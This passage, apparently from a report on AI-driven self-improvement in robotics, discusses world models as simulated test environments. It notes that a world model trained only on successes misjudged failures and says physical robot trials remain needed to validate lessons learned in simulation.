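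Luo and colleagues consider world models the closest physical counterpart to the easy-to-run tests that let software improve itself, but the models need to keep learning from real failures. In one study they review, a world model adapted only to successful attempts classified most failed attempts as successes. Adapting it to failures that researchers had checked by executing the attempts greatly reduced this error.

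Better simulation would therefore reduce the number of physical rounds behind each lesson, but some would still be needed. Even if an improver could collect thousands of lessons a day in a simulator, its developers would still need something like the 1,070 robot-hours of matched trials to find out whether those lessons make real robots learn better.
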